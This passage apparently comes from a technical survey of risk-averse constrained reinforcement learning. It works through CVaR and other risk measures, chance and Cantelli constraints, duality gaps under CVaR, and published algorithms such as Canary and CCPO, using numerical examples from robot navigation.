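Majumdar and Pavone defend homogeneity by treating the scaling of costs as a change of units, but the axiom requires more than this argument supports. The entropic measure's parameter γ also has units (0.01 per second is the same as 0.6 per minute), so a designer who converts γ along with the costs gets consistent answers. Homogeneity rules out any level of harm at which the attitude to risk changes, such as the number of casualties that fills a hospital.

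Between 2000 and 2002, three groups independently proposed keeping monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity and dropping homogeneity. The resulting convex risk measures also take the worst expected cost over alternative distributions, but they subtract a penalty c(Q) for implausible ones:

ρ(Z) = sup over Q of (E_Q[Z] − c(Q)).

A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is 0 for every Q in the envelope and infinite for every other Q. For the entropic measure, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, divided by γ. With γ = 0.01, the worst Q for policy B raises the probability of a blocked road from 0.05 to 0.28. The expected cost under this Q is 56.0, and subtracting the penalty of 28.3 gives the 27.7 in the table.

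Optimized certainty equivalents, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in the 1980s, are a large family that includes both CVaR and the entropic measure. For costs, they have the form

ρ(Z) = min over t of (t + E[ℓ(Z − t)]),

where ℓ is a convex, increasing function with ℓ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero, or a kink there whose two slopes lie on either side of 1. As in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, t is an amount paid in advance and ℓ sets the price of the remainder. Taking ℓ(x) = x₊/α gives CVaR, and ℓ(x) = (exp(γx) − 1)/γ gives the entropic measure. If ℓ consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, scaling the cost scales the result and the measure is coherent. Slopes of 0.5 and 5.5, for example, give half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. Most other choices of ℓ give a measure that is convex but not coherent. With ℓ(x) = x + βx² the formula produces the mean plus β times the variance,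 and the failure of monotonicity has a simple explanation: this ℓ is not increasing everywhere.

Coherence also has statistical drawbacks. An algorithm can learn VaR directly by minimising the quantile loss from the previous section, but CVaR has no such loss function. If it had one, an estimate of 100 would minimise the average loss both for policy B and for a policy whose cost is always 100, and therefore also for a coin toss between them. But the coin toss has a CVaR of 125. Algorithms therefore learn CVaR indirectly, from a set of quantiles or together with VaR. Expectiles are the only coherent measures with a suitable loss function. An expectile is the level m at which the average excess above m, multiplied by a chosen factor of at least 1, equals the average shortfall below m. With a factor of 19, policy B has an expectile of 100.

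CVaR is also far more sensitive than VaR to single extreme records. If a faulty sensor logs a cost of one million in one episode out of a thousand, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by about 10,000, while VaR barely changes. Föllmer and Weber point out that convex measures are meant to respond to the tail. This sensitivity helps a safety engineer when the extreme record is real, but it is a serious nuisance when the record is an error.

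None of the four axioms concerns time. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan breaks a CVaR limit at the start, even though it satisfies the same limit from every state the agent can reach one step later.

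## Ways to write the constrained problem

After choosing a risk measure ρ, a designer must decide where to apply it. The constrained Markov decision process contains two expected values, one of return and one of cost, and ρ can replace either or both. Within a constraint, ρ can apply to the total cost of an episode, to the remaining cost at every step, or to the cost of individual steps. These choices can lead to different policies even when ρ and the budget stay the same.

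### Risk in the constraint, the objective or both

Write R for the return. The formulation closest to the ordinary one changes only the constraint:

maximise E[R] subject to ρ(Z) ≤ d.

Maximizing expected return while constraining a risk measure of cost protects against rare, large costs and treats return as averaging out over many episodes. Zhang and Weng use a general form of this problem with any number of constraints and a separate risk measure for each. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses it with CVaR and other spectral measures.

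Another formulation changes only the objective. Since ρ measures losses, it applies to −R, and the sign is then reversed:

maximise −ρ(−R) subject to E[Z] ≤ d.

With CVaR, the objective is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. This protects against failing at the task, and suits an operator who pays for small repairs out of one account but cannot afford a failed mission. The most cautious formulation uses risk measures in both places:

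maximise −ρ(−R) subject to ρ(Z) ≤ d.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) allows CVaR in the objective, the constraints or both, although it measures risk per step. The designer chooses α separately for the objective and each constraint, and setting α = 1 reduces CVaR to the mean.

A third policy shows how the formulations differ. Suppose policies A and B from the earlier sections earn returns of 8 and 10 in every episode. Policy C has a cost of 10 in every episode, like A, but its return is 30 half the time and −8 otherwise, for a mean of 11. The risk measure is CVaR at α = 0.1, and the budget is 25. With risk only in the constraint, B is ruled out by its CVaR of 100, and C is best because it has a higher mean return than A. With risk only in the objective, all three policies meet the limit on mean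 cost, and B is best because its worst returns are the highest. With risk in both places, A is best.

Whether the total cost is discounted also matters. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of undiscounted cost and uses discounting only to help the learning algorithm. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 200 at step 200 is discounted to about 27. If policy B met its blocked road at step 200, its discounted CVaR would be about 13, well within the budget.

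Random starting states create a similar problem. Zhang and Weng compute CVaR for each starting state and average the results, which they describe as the more cautious choice. It is more cautious than averaging the cost over starting states first and then taking the CVaR, but no real episode has that averaged cost. Suppose half of all episodes start on a quiet street and cost 0, and the other half start on a busy street and cost 50. The average of the two CVaRs is 25, while the worst tenth of all episodes cost 50 each.

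### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies ρ once, to the total cost. Nested risk applies it again at every step to the cost still to come:

ρ(c₀ + γρ(c₁ + γρ(c₂ + …))),

where each inner ρ uses the probabilities that hold given what has happened so far. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses nested coherent measures in both the objective and the constraints, and *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) extends this to agents that cannot observe the full state.

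Consider two independent steps, each of which costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, with no discounting. The total is 200 with probability 0.01 and 100 with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that cost 200 and another 9% that cost 100, so the static CVaR is

(0.01 × 200 + 0.09 × 100) / 0.1 = 110.

The nested calculation starts with the last step. The worst 10% of cases there all cost 100, so that step's CVaR is 100. The calculation then treats this 100 as a certain future cost and adds the first step's CVaR, also 100. The nested CVaR is 200, the worst case, which has a probability of only 1%. Over ten such steps, nested CVaR is 1,000, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion, while static CVaR is about 285.

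Nested risk also depends on when the agent learns what the cost will be. If a single draw at the start decided the total, with the same probabilities as before, the nested CVaR would be 110 instead of 200. A learned distribution of total cost is therefore not enough to compute nested risk. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under fairly broad assumptions, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that both depend solely on the distribution of the total and remain consistent from one step to the next.

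A nested CVaR constraint can be less cautious than a static one. Suppose each episode takes one of two roads with equal probability. The first costs 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is 50. The second always costs 60. Nested CVaR is then 60, because the second road has the higher CVaR and is taken in more than a tenth of episodes. Static CVaR is 70, because the worst tenth of total costs includes the 2.5% of episodes that cost 100, and the other 7.5% cost 60. With a budget of 65, this policy satisfies the nested constraint but violates the static one.

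Nested risk keeps a step-by-step recursion like Bellman's, which makes planning easier. But if a designer has promised that the worst tenth of episodes will have an average cost of at most 25, only static risk expresses that promise directly. A later section compares the best policies under the two kinds of risk.

### Per-step risk

Per-step risk applies ρ to the cost of a single step drawn at random from all the steps the policy takes. In a discounted problem, step t is drawn with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early steps carry more weight. Lee and colleagues use this version for both return and cost.

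In the earlier pedestrian example, each second spent too close incurs a cost of 1. Suppose every episode lasts 200 seconds. Policy A incurs this cost in 5% of the seconds of every episode, and policy B incurs it in every second of 5% of episodes. With equal weight on every second, 5% of all steps have a cost of 1 under either policy, so the per-step CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for both. The per-episode CVaR is 10 for A and 100 for B. Per-step risk does not depend on whether harm is spread across episodes or concentrated in a few, although that distinction was the original reason for looking beyond the mean.

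Applying the risk measure to per-step cost suits harm that depends on a single moment, such as excessive speed or force. It also suits machines that run indefinitely rather than in episodes. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of per-step cost in problems without episodes, including machine replacement and energy storage, and its objective can also include a weighted mean cost.

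Lee and colleagues argue that per-step risk can be more sensitive than discounted static risk to rare harm late in an episode. This is true if α is small enough, but it may have to be very small. At γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of about 0.00007, so at α = 0.1 even a disaster that is certain to happen at that step barely changes the result.

In the navigation experiments, the constrained agent's mean cost over the last ten episodes was 0 on all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for an agent trained without constraints. On the Button task, the return also fell from 24.3 to 2.6. Ten episodes without cost are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, harm in a quarter of episodes.

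CVaR can also apply to uncertainty about the current state. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), the agent cannot see the full state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 5% chance that a child is behind a parked van, and driving on would cost 100 if the child is there and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of driving on is 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50. The method adds up the expected values of these immediate risks over time, so it protects against hidden dangers at each step but does not limit the tail of the total cost.

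### Limits on the probability of harm

Many safety requirements are about probabilities. A chance constraint requires

P(Z > d) ≤ α,

which is the same as requiring that VaR at level α is at most d. The table shows which constraints admit policy B, with α = 0.1 where it applies.

| Constraint | Value for policy B | Admits B? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 10 | yes |
| Probability of a cost above 25 at most 10% | 5% | yes |
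| CVaR at most 25 | 100 | no |
| Worst case at most 25 | 200 | no |

The chance constraint admits B because it ignores how far a cost exceeds 25. This is a serious weakness if a cost of 200 means a much worse injury than a cost of 30. But if the limit is a battery's capacity, the robot stops however far the cost exceeds it, so the operator needs to control the probability of running out. Although VaR is not subadditive, as the previous section showed, a chance constraint still holds when policies that satisfy it are mixed at random. If two policies each exceed the limit in at most 10% of episodes, choosing between them by coin toss also exceeds it in at most 10%. Such a mixture can violate a CVaR limit even when both policies satisfy it.

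*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the related requirement that a humanoid or aerial robot stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This kind of requirement can sometimes be written as an ordinary limit on mean cost. If leaving the safe set ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost, the undiscounted mean cost is the probability of leaving the safe set.

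Given a limit d on accumulated cost, an algorithm can record 1 for each episode whose cost exceeds d and 0 for every other episode. When violations are rare, almost every record is 0, so the algorithm learns little about how to avoid them. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the chance constraint with a stricter one that uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost.

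Their constraint comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random number can exceed its mean by h or more. For any u ≥ 0, an episode with Z − μ ≥ h also has (Z − μ + u)² ≥ (h + u)², so

P(Z − μ ≥ h) ≤ E[(Z − μ + u)²]/(h + u)² = (σ² + u²)/(h + u)².

The right side is smallest at u = σ²/h, which gives

P(Z − μ ≥ h) ≤ σ²/(σ² + h²).

Now set h = d − μ, assuming that the mean is below the budget. The probability of exceeding d is at most α if σ² ≤ α(σ² + (d − μ)²), which rearranges to

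μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

Policy B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 43.6. At α = 0.1 the square root in the Cantelli constraint is 3, so B's score is 10 + 3 × 43.6, or about 141. This exceeds the budget of 25, although B meets the chance constraint. The score is the highest CVaR possible for any distribution with the same mean and variance, so a policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint and therefore the chance constraint.

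As the previous section showed, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not coherent, and the distortion grows as α shrinks. At α = 0.02 the multiple is 7, so B scores about 315 and would fail a budget of 250, even though its cost never exceeds 200.

Tangri and Calliess accept this in return for steadier estimates. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with α = 0.02, an estimate of CVaR depends mainly on the worst 20, while the mean and standard deviation use every episode that has any cost. They find that, relative to the quantity being estimated, the variance of the Cantelli estimate stays bounded as α shrinks, while that of the CVaR estimate grows like 1/α. This advantage depends on most episodes having some cost and on the assumption that those costs are not too unequal. If they are very unequal, a few extreme episodes dominate the standard deviation as well. Battery use fits these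 conditions much better than rare collisions do.

### The Cantelli experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested their algorithm, Canary, in three simulated tasks with α = 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy squares. They compared Canary with four other algorithms. CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit CVaR, CPO here limits the recorded share of violations, and PPO has no constraint. Each cell of the table gives the share of episodes over the cost limit, then the mean return, averaged over 30 training runs.

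| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Canary kept the violation rate within 2% in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on both PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-CPO did so in none of its runs on EcoAnt, 87% on PointGoal and 53% on IcyLake. On PointGoal, where the two were equally reliable, CVaR-CPO had the higher average return, though its returns varied a lot between runs.

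These results are evidence about the algorithms more than the constraints. If a policy's CVaR at α = 0.02 is within the limit, the policy can exceed that limit in at most 2% of episodes. CVaR-CPO's violation rate on EcoAnt was 3.8%, so it failed to enforce its constraint. Canary did not fully enforce its Cantelli constraint either: the constraint was still violated at the end of every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Few episodes exceeded the limit, though, because the Cantelli constraint is much stricter than the 2% target. The rates are averages over the second half of training, so they describe many successive policies, not only the final one.

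The experiments are strong evidence against assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. Given the means and standard deviations on EcoAnt, a normal distribution would predict about one violation in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Choosing α and the budget

The budget d is easiest to choose when cost has a physical meaning, such as battery charge or seconds of dangerous proximity. The level α determines how much of the tail the budget covers, so the two have to be chosen together. Policy B's CVaR is 10/α for α of at least 0.05, so B meets a budget of 25 only if α is at least 0.4. A smaller α gives more protection against rare harm but leaves fewer acceptable policies and fewer episodes from which to estimate the tail.

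What a budget limits depends on how cost is defined. The robot-navigation system above charges a cost when the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and ends the episode if it collides. These early costs help the robot learn before it crashes. But ending the episode also stops costs from building up, so a collision needs a large cost of its own. Otherwise, a quick crash could incur less total cost than a long drive past many pedestrians.

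One way to find a realistic budget is to find the lowest achievable risk. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) first find the lowest achievable CVaR of total cost, then choose the policy with the lowest mean cost among those that achieve it. The second stage matters because policies with the same CVaR can have very different mean costs. For example, at α = 0.1, policy B has the same CVaR as a policy that always costs 100, but a very different mean cost. In four test domains, their method achieved the optimal CVaR with a lower mean cost than the previous best algorithm.

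The same idea works when return is separate from cost. A designer can first train a policy only to minimise risk, and then set d somewhat above the risk this policy reaches, so that the final policy can take some risk to do the task. With a neural network, the first stage may miss the safest policy, so a lower level of risk may still be achievable.

A conservative constraint may also need calibrating. When Tangri and Calliess varied α on IcyLake, the violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the level they had set. A designer who measured this gap could relax α and recover some return, but would then rely on the measurement instead of Cantelli's inequality.

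### When no policy meets the limit

If the lowest achievable CVaR is 30, no policy can meet a budget of 25. Methods that penalize constraint violations then keep raising the penalty, so the agent increasingly ignores the task and tries only to reduce cost. Zhang and Weng instead add a term proportional to log(d − ρ(Z)) to the objective for each constraint, where d is the budget and ρ(Z) is the risk. This term falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches the budget and is undefined beyond it, so the method needs a safe policy to start from.

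Canary has a fallback for when no small change to the current policy would meet both of its constraints. If such a change can bring the mean cost within the budget, Canary reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint as far as possible. Otherwise, it reduces the mean cost first. In both cases it ignores return until a normal update becomes possible again. The fallback can make an unsafe policy safe again, but not if no policy can meet the budget.

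An impossible limit is often hard to distinguish from a failure to learn. Tangri and Calliess tried twelve settings of CPPO on IcyLake, and all ended with violation rates between 32% and 37%, even when the penalty on violations reached its maximum. Canary's results on the same task show that the limit was achievable.

McCarthy and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one. The safe path met the budget, but under some conditions a risk-averse agent took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to too little exploration, caused by overestimating the cost of the long path. An agent that stands still may satisfy a safety constraint, so a designer also has to check that the policy does something useful.

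*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by running the trained policy on fresh episodes and computing an upper confidence bound on each violation probability. The method accepts the policy only if every bound is within its limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". For a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, a policy needs at least 149 test episodes to pass, even if none of them has a violation.

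### Several constraints at once

A robot may need separate limits on collisions, battery use and damage to cargo. In Zhang and Weng's formulation, each has its own cost function, risk measure and limit, and a policy must satisfy every limit. Lee and colleagues give each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier and its own value of t from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Adding the costs together and setting one limit instead lets the agent accept more collisions in exchange for less damage to cargo. That trade-off is reasonable if both costs are repair bills, but not if the collisions injure people.

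Separate limits can allow too much harm overall. If three kinds of accident may each happen in up to 2% of episodes, and they never happen together, then up to 6% of episodes may include an accident. To keep the total at 2% whatever the overlap, the designer can divide it between them, for example by allowing each about 0.67%. Testing each smaller limit then takes about 450 episodes without that kind of accident, compared with 149 for a limit of 2%.

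## How the constraint and the objective affect each other

Most algorithms for constrained problems subtract a penalty for cost from the return and adjust the size of the penalty until the policy stays within the budget. When the budget limits mean cost, there is a penalty size for which the policy with the best return within the budget also has the best penalised return. Such a penalty may not exist when the budget limits CVaR.

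### A price on cost

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price, in units of return, of each unit of risk above the budget. The penalised objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(ρ(Z) − d).

The Lagrangian subtracts λ times any excess over the limit from a policy's return, and adds λ times any unused margin. The Lagrangian of a policy that meets the limit is therefore at least as high as its return, so for any fixed λ, the highest Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the limit, and strong duality holds when this gap is zero.

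The slow and fast routes from the first section have costs of 0 and 50, and the budget on mean cost is 25. If the routes earn returns of 8 and 10, and the agent takes the fast route with probability q, the Lagrangian is 8 + 2q − λ(50q − 25). At λ = 0.04 the terms in q cancel, and the Lagrangian is 9 for every q. The best return within the budget is also 9, at q = 0.5, so there is no duality gap.

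Return and mean cost are both linear in the visit frequencies x(s, a), so Altman could write the problem as a linear program. A linear program with a solution has no duality gap. Geometrically, if each policy is plotted as a point with mean cost on one axis and return on the other, choosing at random between two policies gives any point on the straight line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, and each point on its upper edge maximizes return minus some fixed multiple of mean cost.

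In 2019, Paternain and co-authors proved that strong duality also holds for constrained reinforcement learning more generally. The theorem, as Lee and colleagues restate it, requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition). The proof needs only the set of achievable returns and costs to be convex, so strong duality holds even though return is not a concave function of the policy.

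### Why CVaR leaves a gap

Suppose that policies A and B are the only ones available, and that at the start of each episode the agent chooses B with probability p and A otherwise. Its mean return is 8 + 2p. A cost of 200 occurs in a fraction 0.05p of episodes, and episodes of A, which cost 10, fill the rest of the worst tenth. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore

(0.05p × 200 + (0.1 − 0.05p) × 10)/0.1 = 10 + 95p.

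This formula holds for p up to about 0.947. Above that, A has too few episodes to fill the worst tenth, and CVaR stays at 100. With a budget of 25, the best choice is p = 15/95, or 0.158, which gives a return of 8.316.

CVaR rises with p and then levels off, so it is concave in p. The Lagrangian subtracts a multiple of CVaR, which makes it convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. It equals 8 + 15λ at p = 0 and 10 − 75λ at p = 1. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 1/45, where both equal 8.333. This is the lowest upper bound the Lagrangian gives, and it is 0.018 above the best achievable return.

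A gap of 0.018 would not matter much by itself, but the correct solution, p = 0.158, does not maximise the Lagrangian for any λ. If λ is below 1/45, the best response is to run only B, whose CVaR is four times the budget. If λ is above 1/45, the best response is to run only A, which leaves 15 units of the budget unused. At λ = 1/45, A and B tie, and both give a higher Lagrangian value than p = 0.158.

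The gap can be much larger. Suppose the risky policy still earns 10 but costs 200 in half of its episodes, and the budget is 105. CVaR is then 10 + 950p until p reaches 0.2, and 200 after that. The best p within the budget is 0.1, which gives a return of 8.2, while the lowest bound from the Lagrangian is 9.

This is consistent with the convexity of coherent risk measures, which does not cover random choices between policies. For a fixed t, G(t) = t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α is an expectation, so its value for a mixture of policies is the weighted average of its values for each policy. Each t therefore gives a straight line when G(t) is plotted against p. CVaR is the minimum of these lines at each p, and a minimum of straight lines is always concave.

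The argument applies to every optimized certainty equivalent, because each is also a minimum over t of an expectation. Spectral risk measures are concave under mixing too, since they are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

Other coherent measures need not be concave under mixing. By Kusuoka's theorem, a law-invariant coherent measure is the highest of several weighted averages of CVaRs, and the highest of several concave functions may not be concave. For example, the expectile with a factor of 19 is 95 for a policy that costs 100 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest, and about 99 for one that costs 615 in 1% of its episodes and nothing in the rest. For a coin toss between the two policies, it is 95.4, below the average of 97. A designer who uses such a measure cannot assume that mixing policies raises risk above the average or that it lowers risk below it.

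### A price that keeps swinging

Algorithms usually search for λ by trial and error. After each round of training, they raise the price if the policy is over budget and lower it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(ρ(Z) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose that η = 0.001 and λ starts at 0, and that the agent finds the best policy for the current price in every round. It first runs B, whose CVaR of 100 is 75 over budget, so λ rises to 0.075. This is above 1/45, so the agent switches to A, and λ falls by 0.015 per round until it is below 1/45 again. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of one round of B and five rounds of A. Whether the delivered policy is safe depends on the round in which training stops.

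Such swings alone do not indicate a duality gap, because they also happen when the budget limits mean cost. In the route example, the agent takes only the slow route or only the fast one at any multiplier other than 0.04. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) note in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that methods based on multipliers can be unstable in practice because the multiplier is sensitive to the changing balance between reward and safety.

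A designer can smooth out the swings in mean cost by choosing at random among the policies from all rounds, because the mixture's mean cost equals the average over the rounds. This does not work for CVaR, because the mixture's CVaR can be higher than the average. Over a full cycle, the average CVaR of A and B is exactly 25, but a mixture of one part B to five parts A has a CVaR of 25.8. The Lagrangian's bound comes from this mixture's return of 8.333. In the example with the larger gap, the agent alternates between the two policies and the average CVaR is 105, but an equal mixture has a CVaR of 200. A training log can therefore show average risk within the budget even when the mixture exceeds it.

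Training a neural network by small gradient steps makes these jumps less abrupt, because the policy changes only a little between updates to λ. But p still tends to rise while λ is too low and fall while λ is too high, so both can keep oscillating.

### Fixing t to close the gap

Since G(t) is linear in p when t is fixed, replacing CVaR by G(t) removes the gap. At t = 10, G is 10 + 95p for every p, and the Lagrangian is

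8 + 2p − λ(95p − 15).

At λ = 2/95 the terms in p cancel and the bound is 8.316, exactly the best return within the budget. This λ is also the rate at which the best return increases with the budget, about 0.021 units of return per extra unit of budget.

G(t) is never below CVaR, so a policy that keeps G(t) within the budget at any fixed t also keeps CVaR within the budget. But a poor choice of t makes the constraint too strict. The table shows the best policy for several values of t when the budget is 25.

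| t | G(t) for the mixture | Best p | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 + 47.5p | none | none |
| 9 | 19 + 85.5p | 0.070 | 8.140 |
| 10 | 10 + 95p | 0.158 | 8.316 |
| 15 | 15 + 92.5p | 0.108 | 8.216 |
| 20 | 20 + 90p | 0.056 | 8.111 |

At t = 5 no policy satisfies the constraint, although A is well within the real budget. Fixing t avoids the duality gap, but the designer then has to search for a suitable value. With one CVaR constraint the search is over a single number, but a spectral measure that combines several CVaR levels needs a separate t for each. The search can also be hard in larger problems, because the return may not rise steadily as t approaches its best value.

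### Duality for per-step risk

Lee and colleagues build a general method on this idea, applying their risk measure to the cost of a single randomly drawn step. A policy's visit frequencies determine the distribution of that cost, and mixing two policies' visit frequencies mixes their per-step cost distributions. Per-step CVaR is therefore concave under mixing, as CVaR of total cost is, and the ordinary Lagrangian can have the same kind of duality gap.

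With t fixed, however, the constraint becomes a limit on the expected value of t + (c(s, a) − t)₊/α. If the objective also uses a risk measure, fixing a separate t for it turns it into an expected reward in the same way. The problem is then a standard constrained Markov decision process with altered rewards and costs. Paternain and co-authors' theorem then applies, so there is no duality gap at that t if Slater's condition holds there.

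Lee and colleagues need a further assumption to cover the search over t as well. Slater's condition must hold throughout a convex, closed and bounded set of values that includes the best t and at least one other. In the example of A and B, some policy strictly satisfies the constraint whenever t is between about 8.33 and 25. The best t is 10, so the interval from 9 to 20 would satisfy the assumption. In a real task, the designer doesn't know the best t beforehand and so cannot easily check the assumption. Lee and colleagues say that in practice the search covers all plausible values of t, and that a reasonable starting guess improves the chance of landing in a suitable set. If the assumption fails, their method still runs but solves only an approximation to the original problem.

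The duality result also covers neural networks. If a network can represent any policy to within an error ε, the dual problem loses at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε times the constant, so the guarantee is useful only if the network is accurate. The result also assumes that the training algorithm finds the best network for each t and λ, which it may not do in practice.

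This result depends on choosing t first, then λ, then the policy. Lee and colleagues leave open whether "full" strong duality holds without conditions. The example of A and B suggests it does not, at least if "full" means choosing λ before both t and the policy. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B at every step and incurs the resulting cost one step later. Apart from the first step, the per-step costs have the same distribution as in the episode example, so nearly the same gap remains.

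### The algorithm for per-step risk

The algorithm wraps around any standard reinforcement learning method. In each round, it first trains the policy with t and λ held fixed, using the altered reward

r + λ(d − t − (c − t)₊/α).

Suppose c is a robot's speed, d is 3.2, t is 3 and α is 0.3. A step at speed 2.9 adds 0.2λ to the reward. A step at 3.3 subtracts 0.8λ, because the excess over t is multiplied by 1/α, or about 3.3. The algorithm then runs the new policy for a few episodes and adjusts λ and t. It raises λ if the estimated constraint value is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. It raises t if c exceeds t on more than a fraction α of the steps and lowers it otherwise, which moves t towards VaR. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

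The altered reward at each step depends only on that step, so the training method doesn't need a record of earlier costs. If the limit is instead on the total cost of an episode, (Z − t)₊ depends on the whole sum, which may not be possible to determine from the current state.

Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the problem in t and λ, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. The number of rounds needed for a tolerance of ε grows like 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε⁸ when the gradients are noisy. They assume that the inner training method always finds a policy whose gradients are close to those of the best one. They also assume that the best achievable Lagrangian changes smoothly with t and λ, which the algorithm can enforce by adding a little random noise to both. A stationary point may not be the best solution, and the theorem does not guarantee that the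 policy from a random round meets the constraint.

The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because every update of t and λ needs another nearly optimal policy. In the experiments, Lee and colleagues trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and made each update after only limited new training.

### Tests on navigation and speed

The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. To create risk in an otherwise deterministic simulator, Lee and colleagues added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum action size. They set α = 0.3, so the constraints covered the worst 30% of steps rather than only rare disasters.

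In the navigation tests, the constrained agents' return fell from 60.2 to 39.2 on Circle and from 21.9 to 13.6 on Goal, smaller drops than the one on Button described earlier. On Push, the constrained agent had a higher return than the unconstrained one, 2.4 against 0.9. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that constraints can guide an agent towards better behaviour. The result also suggests that the unconstrained agent had not learned the task well, because a constraint cannot raise the best achievable return.

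The navigation tests provide little evidence about CVaR itself. Each step had a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit was 0. The CVaR and the mean are both 0 only when no step ever has a cost, so the choice of α doesn't change which policies satisfy the limit. Because costs are never negative, no policy can be strictly below the limit. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the duality theorem does not cover these tests.

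The speed tests are more informative. They used four simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. Each body's speed limit (3.21 for HalfCheetah) was half the highest speed that a PPO-trained agent had reached. With well-chosen step sizes, λ and t settled around steady values, with some fluctuation, and rewards became more stable during training. Over 100 test episodes, the final t matched the speed that the agent exceeded in 30% of steps, as expected from the CVaR formula.

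That match is evidence that the search over t works. It doesn't show that the CVaR constraint prevents more harm than a constraint on mean speed, because the experiments included no agent with a mean-speed constraint. Success also depended on long training and tuning. Lee and colleagues trained agents for 5 to 18 million steps and tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ on Hopper and Walker2d. They returned each agent to the same starting state after every episode, which makes learning easier but leaves other starting states untested.

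### When the gradients conflict

A multiplier sets how much weight safety gets, but an update that improves return can still make the policy less safe. Hao and colleagues' method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), instead computes two update directions for the network weights: g, which raises return fastest, and h, which lowers risk fastest. The directions conflict when their inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is negative, meaning that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

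When they conflict, CCPO removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

g⁺ = g − (⟨g, h⟩/‖h‖²) h, and h⁺ = h − (⟨g, h⟩/‖g‖²) g.

After this projection, g⁺ is at right angles to h, so to first order, a small step along g⁺ raises return without changing risk. Likewise, a small step along h⁺ lowers risk without changing return. A small step along any sum of g⁺ and h⁺ with positive weights therefore improves both return and risk. These sums form the cone in the method's name.

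Suppose the network has two weights, with g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), is at right angles to h, so updating in that direction would not improve safety to first order. The projections are g⁺ = (1, 1) and h⁺ = (0, 1). CCPO scales the projections to equal length, whatever the lengths of g and h, and adds them, which gives a direction of about (0.41, 1). This direction has a positive inner product with both g and h.

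A step that is too long could still undo the gains, because the gradients change as the policy moves. Hao and colleagues prove that a single update raises return and lowers risk if the step size is below 1/(2M), where M is the larger of two constants that bound how fast the gradients of return and risk can change. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact and that the two directions are not exactly opposite. Sampled gradients contain errors, so an actual training step can fail to raise return or lower risk. The improvement also shrinks as the angle between the two directions approaches 180 degrees. When they are almost opposite, CCPO follows h alone.

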